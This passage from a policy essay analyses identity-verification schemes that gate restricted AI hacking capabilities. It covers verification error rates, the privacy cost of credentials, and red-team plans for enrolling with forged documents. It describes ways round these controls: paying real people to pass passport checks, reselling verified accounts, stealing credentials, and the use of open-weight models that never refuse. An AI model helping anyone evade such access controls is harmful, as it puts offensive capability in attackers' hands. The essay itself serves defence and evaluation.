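Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how often its programme admits impostors or refuses honest professionals. The closest evidence, from tests of similar identity checks elsewhere, suggests that the 3% refusal rate for honest people used in the calculation is too low.

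*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial products on 3,991 people in the United States. Each participant photographed an identity card and took a selfie on their own phone, once for each product. All participants were who they said they were, but the best product rejected 10.5% of them. Three others rejected between 14.3% and 15.8%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average.

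Participants didn't learn whether they had passed, so they couldn't retake a blurred photograph as a real applicant might. Failure rates should therefore be lower for people who get several attempts. But retrying won't help everyone, since someone with a poor camera or a face that the software handles badly may fail repeatedly.

That study didn't include impostors. The US Department of Homeland Security tested seven document-checking systems on genuine cards from Maryland and California and on forgeries that its investigators helped supply. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven missed the minimum standard for catching forgeries. One wrongly refused only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another refused more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes.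 One system met the department's stricter security goal.

Systems did better at face matching in the same series of tests, with 10 of 16 meeting the minimum standards for matching a selfie to a document, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Results for liveness detection, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera, varied widely. The document results cover only two American states' cards and don't name the vendors, so they don't show how Persona, the contractor for Anthropic and OpenAI, would have done. Reading the signed chip in the tester's Brazilian passport would avoid having to judge a photograph.

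Retries also help forgers. If a checker accepts 13.8% of forgeries and judges each one independently, someone who submits five different forgeries has a 52% chance of getting at least one through. A scheme should limit repeat applications from people rejected for suspected forgery and send doubtful cases to a human reviewer.

But better forgery detection doesn't stop attackers who present genuine documents. Suppose 55 of the 100 attackers in the calculation present genuine documents, either their own or those of somebody they have paid, and 97% of these pass the identity check. The other 45 present forgeries, of which 13.8% pass. Of the roughly 60 attackers who pass, about 53 would have genuine documents and 6 would have forgeries, so a perfect forgery detector would still admit about 53.

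### Accounts that somebody else verified

People already buy access to AI models through other people's accounts. Qian, in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes "transfer stations", which forward requests from users in China through accounts registered elsewhere, often at a tenth of the official price. When Anthropic began asking some users for a passport and a selfie, suppliers could recruit real people in poorer countries to complete the check. Qian's description of the recruiting is based partly on informal conversations and gives no success rate.

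The resold accounts that Qian describes show that a verified name may not identify the user, because someone can pay another person to present a passport for the identity check. An investigator who uncovered that name would find someone who may never have used the model. This weakens the main advantage of named accounts and of escrow. Most of the resold accounts are ordinary ones, though, so they don't show that anyone is selling access to the vetted programmes.

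The login company Okta examined two smaller resellers in 2026 and found each had fewer than 1,000 users. It hadn't yet seen passkeys used in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks, and it recommends requiring them. This is weak evidence that passkeys prevent such fraud, because Okta sells passkey support and much of the fraud exploits free trials that may never have asked for a passkey. A passkey would stop bots from registering accounts in bulk, but a recruited person can register a passkey and then let a reseller route requests through their session.

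Verification seems to raise the price of fraud. A University of Cambridge index tracks what sellers charge to verify a fake account by text message. Prices start at 8 cents but are high in Japan and Australia, partly because of rules requiring photo ID (Min, 2025, *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*). Those prices are for a phone number, and a professional's account should cost far more.

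An attacker might prefer to steal a credential instead of applying for one. *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (Markovic, 2026) describes a market for data that malware has copied from people's computers. Buyers can search it by the victim's job, employer and access, so an attacker could look specifically for a penetration tester's login. Keys that can't leave the device protect the tester from this kind of theft better than a stricter check at enrolment would.

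### How quickly a crowd shrinks

The second illustrative calculation starts with 8,000 credential holders, roughly the number admitted under the stricter check. Only 0.5% of them live in the tester's country, 25% hold her certification, and 20% use the model on a given day:

$$8{,}000 \times 0.005 = 40, \qquad 40 \times 0.25 = 10, \qquad 10 \times 0.2 = 2$$

If she reveals her country, her anonymity set falls to 40. Revealing her certification as well reduces it to 10, and an observer who also knows which of those 10 were working that day can narrow it to 2. Country narrows the set the most, and if she hides it, the set is 400 instead of 2. This calculation assumes that the three facts are unrelated. If nearly every vetted professional in Portugal has the same certificate, revealing hers along with her country barely shrinks the set further.

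She may reveal some of this unintentionally. Celi and colleagues warn that a proof can identify a user when an observer combines it with the issuer's identity and the user's location. They suggest letting users see and adjust the statement before their software proves it. The tester could choose better if the screen also showed roughly how many holders match the statement.

Linking her sessions makes the problem worse with each additional day. Suppose the provider recognises her on a second day, and the observer knows the working days of all ten people who match. Each of the other nine has a 4% chance of having worked on both days, so on average fewer than one of them remains a candidate. If her sessions were unlinkable, the observer would have two candidates on each day but couldn't combine the days to narrow the list.

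A provider can ask for much better evidence than it does now without learning more about the tester, because it still receives only the word "eligible" however strict the checks at enrolment are. With stricter checks, the issuer does learn more about the applicant, and the crowd shrinks because fewer people qualify. In the first calculation the crowd falls from 9,663 to 7,940, which makes almost no difference to any one holder.

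More specific attributes reduce privacy because each one shrinks the group of people the credential holder could be. A provider that wants to know a professional's country as well as her eligibility should therefore have a reason, such as an embargo.

Session linking also puts security and privacy in conflict, because the history that reveals a slow attack also reveals the person. A provider-specific pseudonym limits that history to one company, but it also hides an attacker who splits the work between two companies. Marshall and colleagues raise a similar concern about biology, where someone could assemble a dangerous answer from several models because they refuse different questions. They recommend common refusal standards, which would help without linking accounts.

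Legal traceability also weakens privacy, because anyone who can coerce the issuer and enough escrow holders can get the tester's name. Only a scheme without escrow prevents this.

### When anyone can download the same ability

Credentials may seem pointless if attackers can soon download an equally capable model. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at offensive security work, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure from the research group Epoch AI. For general ability, Epoch AI puts the average gap since January at four months.

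The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, suggests that the gap has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights were released in November, matched Mythos 5, a restricted model from June, on three simulated company networks. Neither completed the hardest network. Kimi never refused, so the institute didn't have to get around any safeguards, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that the previous version had scored 32.2% in July on a government test on which leading US models averaged 76.2%.

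Estimates vary with the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison of various abilities, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public benchmarks may understate the gap.

Even so, vetting can't keep a hacking ability from criminals for long. It gives defenders a head start of perhaps half a year, whose value depends on how they use it. By October, The Hacker News reports, the organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 software flaws, before attackers had the same tools. But a verified flaw is dangerous until someone repairs it and users install the repair. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per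 exploit, before users had received the updates.

Each new frontier model is ahead of downloadable models for a while, so there will usually be some capability worth restricting, but which capability will keep changing. A provider should review each tier about twice a year. When a downloadable model can do what a tier unlocks, the provider should ask for less evidence or open the tier to everyone. The objection that downloadable models soon catch up is strongest against schemes that collect passports, since the capability may stay scarce for six months while the record of who used it lasts for years. Biology may justify a slower timetable, because a six-month delay matters more when the harm could be a pandemic.

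### Who gets left out

Vetting may also strengthen large firms and rich countries. A firm with better tools can win more clients, whose references help it qualify for the next tier. A freelancer limited to the lowest tier falls further behind with each new model.

An average refusal rate can hide this. In the first calculation, the stricter check admitted 80% of the 9,900 honest applicants. Suppose 6,600 of those applicants work for established firms and 3,300 are freelancers or work for small firms. If the check admits 92% of the first group and 56% of the second, it still admits 7,920 people in total, but refuses 8% of the first group and 44% of the second.

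Identity documents add another barrier. Celi and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no formal identification. Few of them are seeking access to restricted AI capabilities, but the estimate doesn't include people whose valid documents foreign checkers have trouble reading. An issuer can also shut someone out later by withdrawing their credential, and Celi and colleagues point out that it might do so because it dislikes what the holder has published.

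The objection is right about the current programmes, but the exclusion comes from their eligibility rules, and hiding names would not change those. A provider could already adopt a fairer rule for named accounts. Credentials do make including individuals less work, because an issuer can check a freelancer once for several providers. But credentials that require a recent phone could exclude more people.

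A provider could admit qualified individuals to the exploit-writing tier with a lower daily limit at first, and pay the issuer's fee for applicants from poorer countries. Every freelancer it admits adds some risk, but refusing them is also a security risk, because some will turn to open models that nobody monitors or to resellers who can read their clients' secrets.

### Tests before and after launch

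**Enrolment with false evidence.** Before launch, the scheme should hire a team to apply with forged passports, borrowed certificates, planted vulnerability credits and dormant companies. Making forged passports is a crime in most places, so the team will need to work with a police laboratory, as the US government's testers did. If $n$ attempts all fail, the team can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below $p$ when

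$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{or roughly} \qquad n \ge \frac{3}{p}$$

Sixty failed attempts therefore show that the rate is probably below 5%, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300.

The team should count results separately for each kind of forgery, because a checker may catch every printed copy and miss a good fake plastic card. *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes login standards, sorts forgeries into "species" by how they were made. The scheme also has to test the specific product it will use. Biometric Update reports that in an earlier US government test of liveness detection, the median error rate for attacks with screens and printouts was 2%, but one system's was 88%. The type of phone also made a significant difference.

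Some testers should enrol honestly and then hand their devices to a colleague, to see whether the provider notices. After launch, the team should keep submitting a few false applications each month without warning the reviewers. It could also track what resellers charge for a vetted account, because a fall to $40 would mean somebody has found a cheap way to get one.

**Refusals by country.** Before launch, the issuer should invite a few hundred known professionals, including freelancers, from different countries to apply, and count how many from each country it wrongly refuses. The issuer should repeat the count after launch, because a provider that never sees nationalities can't count refusals by country. Small samples give only rough rates. If the issuer refuses 10 of 100 applicants from a country, the true rate could be from about 5% to 18%.

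Comparing many countries also produces false alarms. With 40 countries and the usual 5% significance level, about two will look unfair by chance. To avoid this, Fatima and colleagues resampled their data many times to see how far groups would differ from the overall rate by chance. They flagged only groups outside a single margin, which for the best product was 4.5 percentage points either side of 10.5%. The issuer could use the same method and publish the results by region rather than by country, because a table showing one applicant from Bolivia would expose that applicant.

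To test whether pseudonyms protect users, the scheme should give an outside team the records that a thief or a curious employee could obtain and ask it to identify people. Before launch, 200 volunteers could use the system for a month on realistic but invented client work. The team would get their 200 pseudonymous logs and a list of their names, and could use whatever it finds about them online. Random matching would get one name right on average, so 60 correct matches would show that the pseudonyms give users too little protection.

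The team should then repeat the test with the issuer's renewal records added, to see what the two organisations could learn by pooling their data. It should also run the test without the prompts, and then without the exact times. If the team can name people only when it has the prompts, a better credential won't help, and the provider should keep prompts for less time or store them somewhere else. After launch, the team should repeat the test every year with consenting users, because new models may get better at recognising people from their writing.
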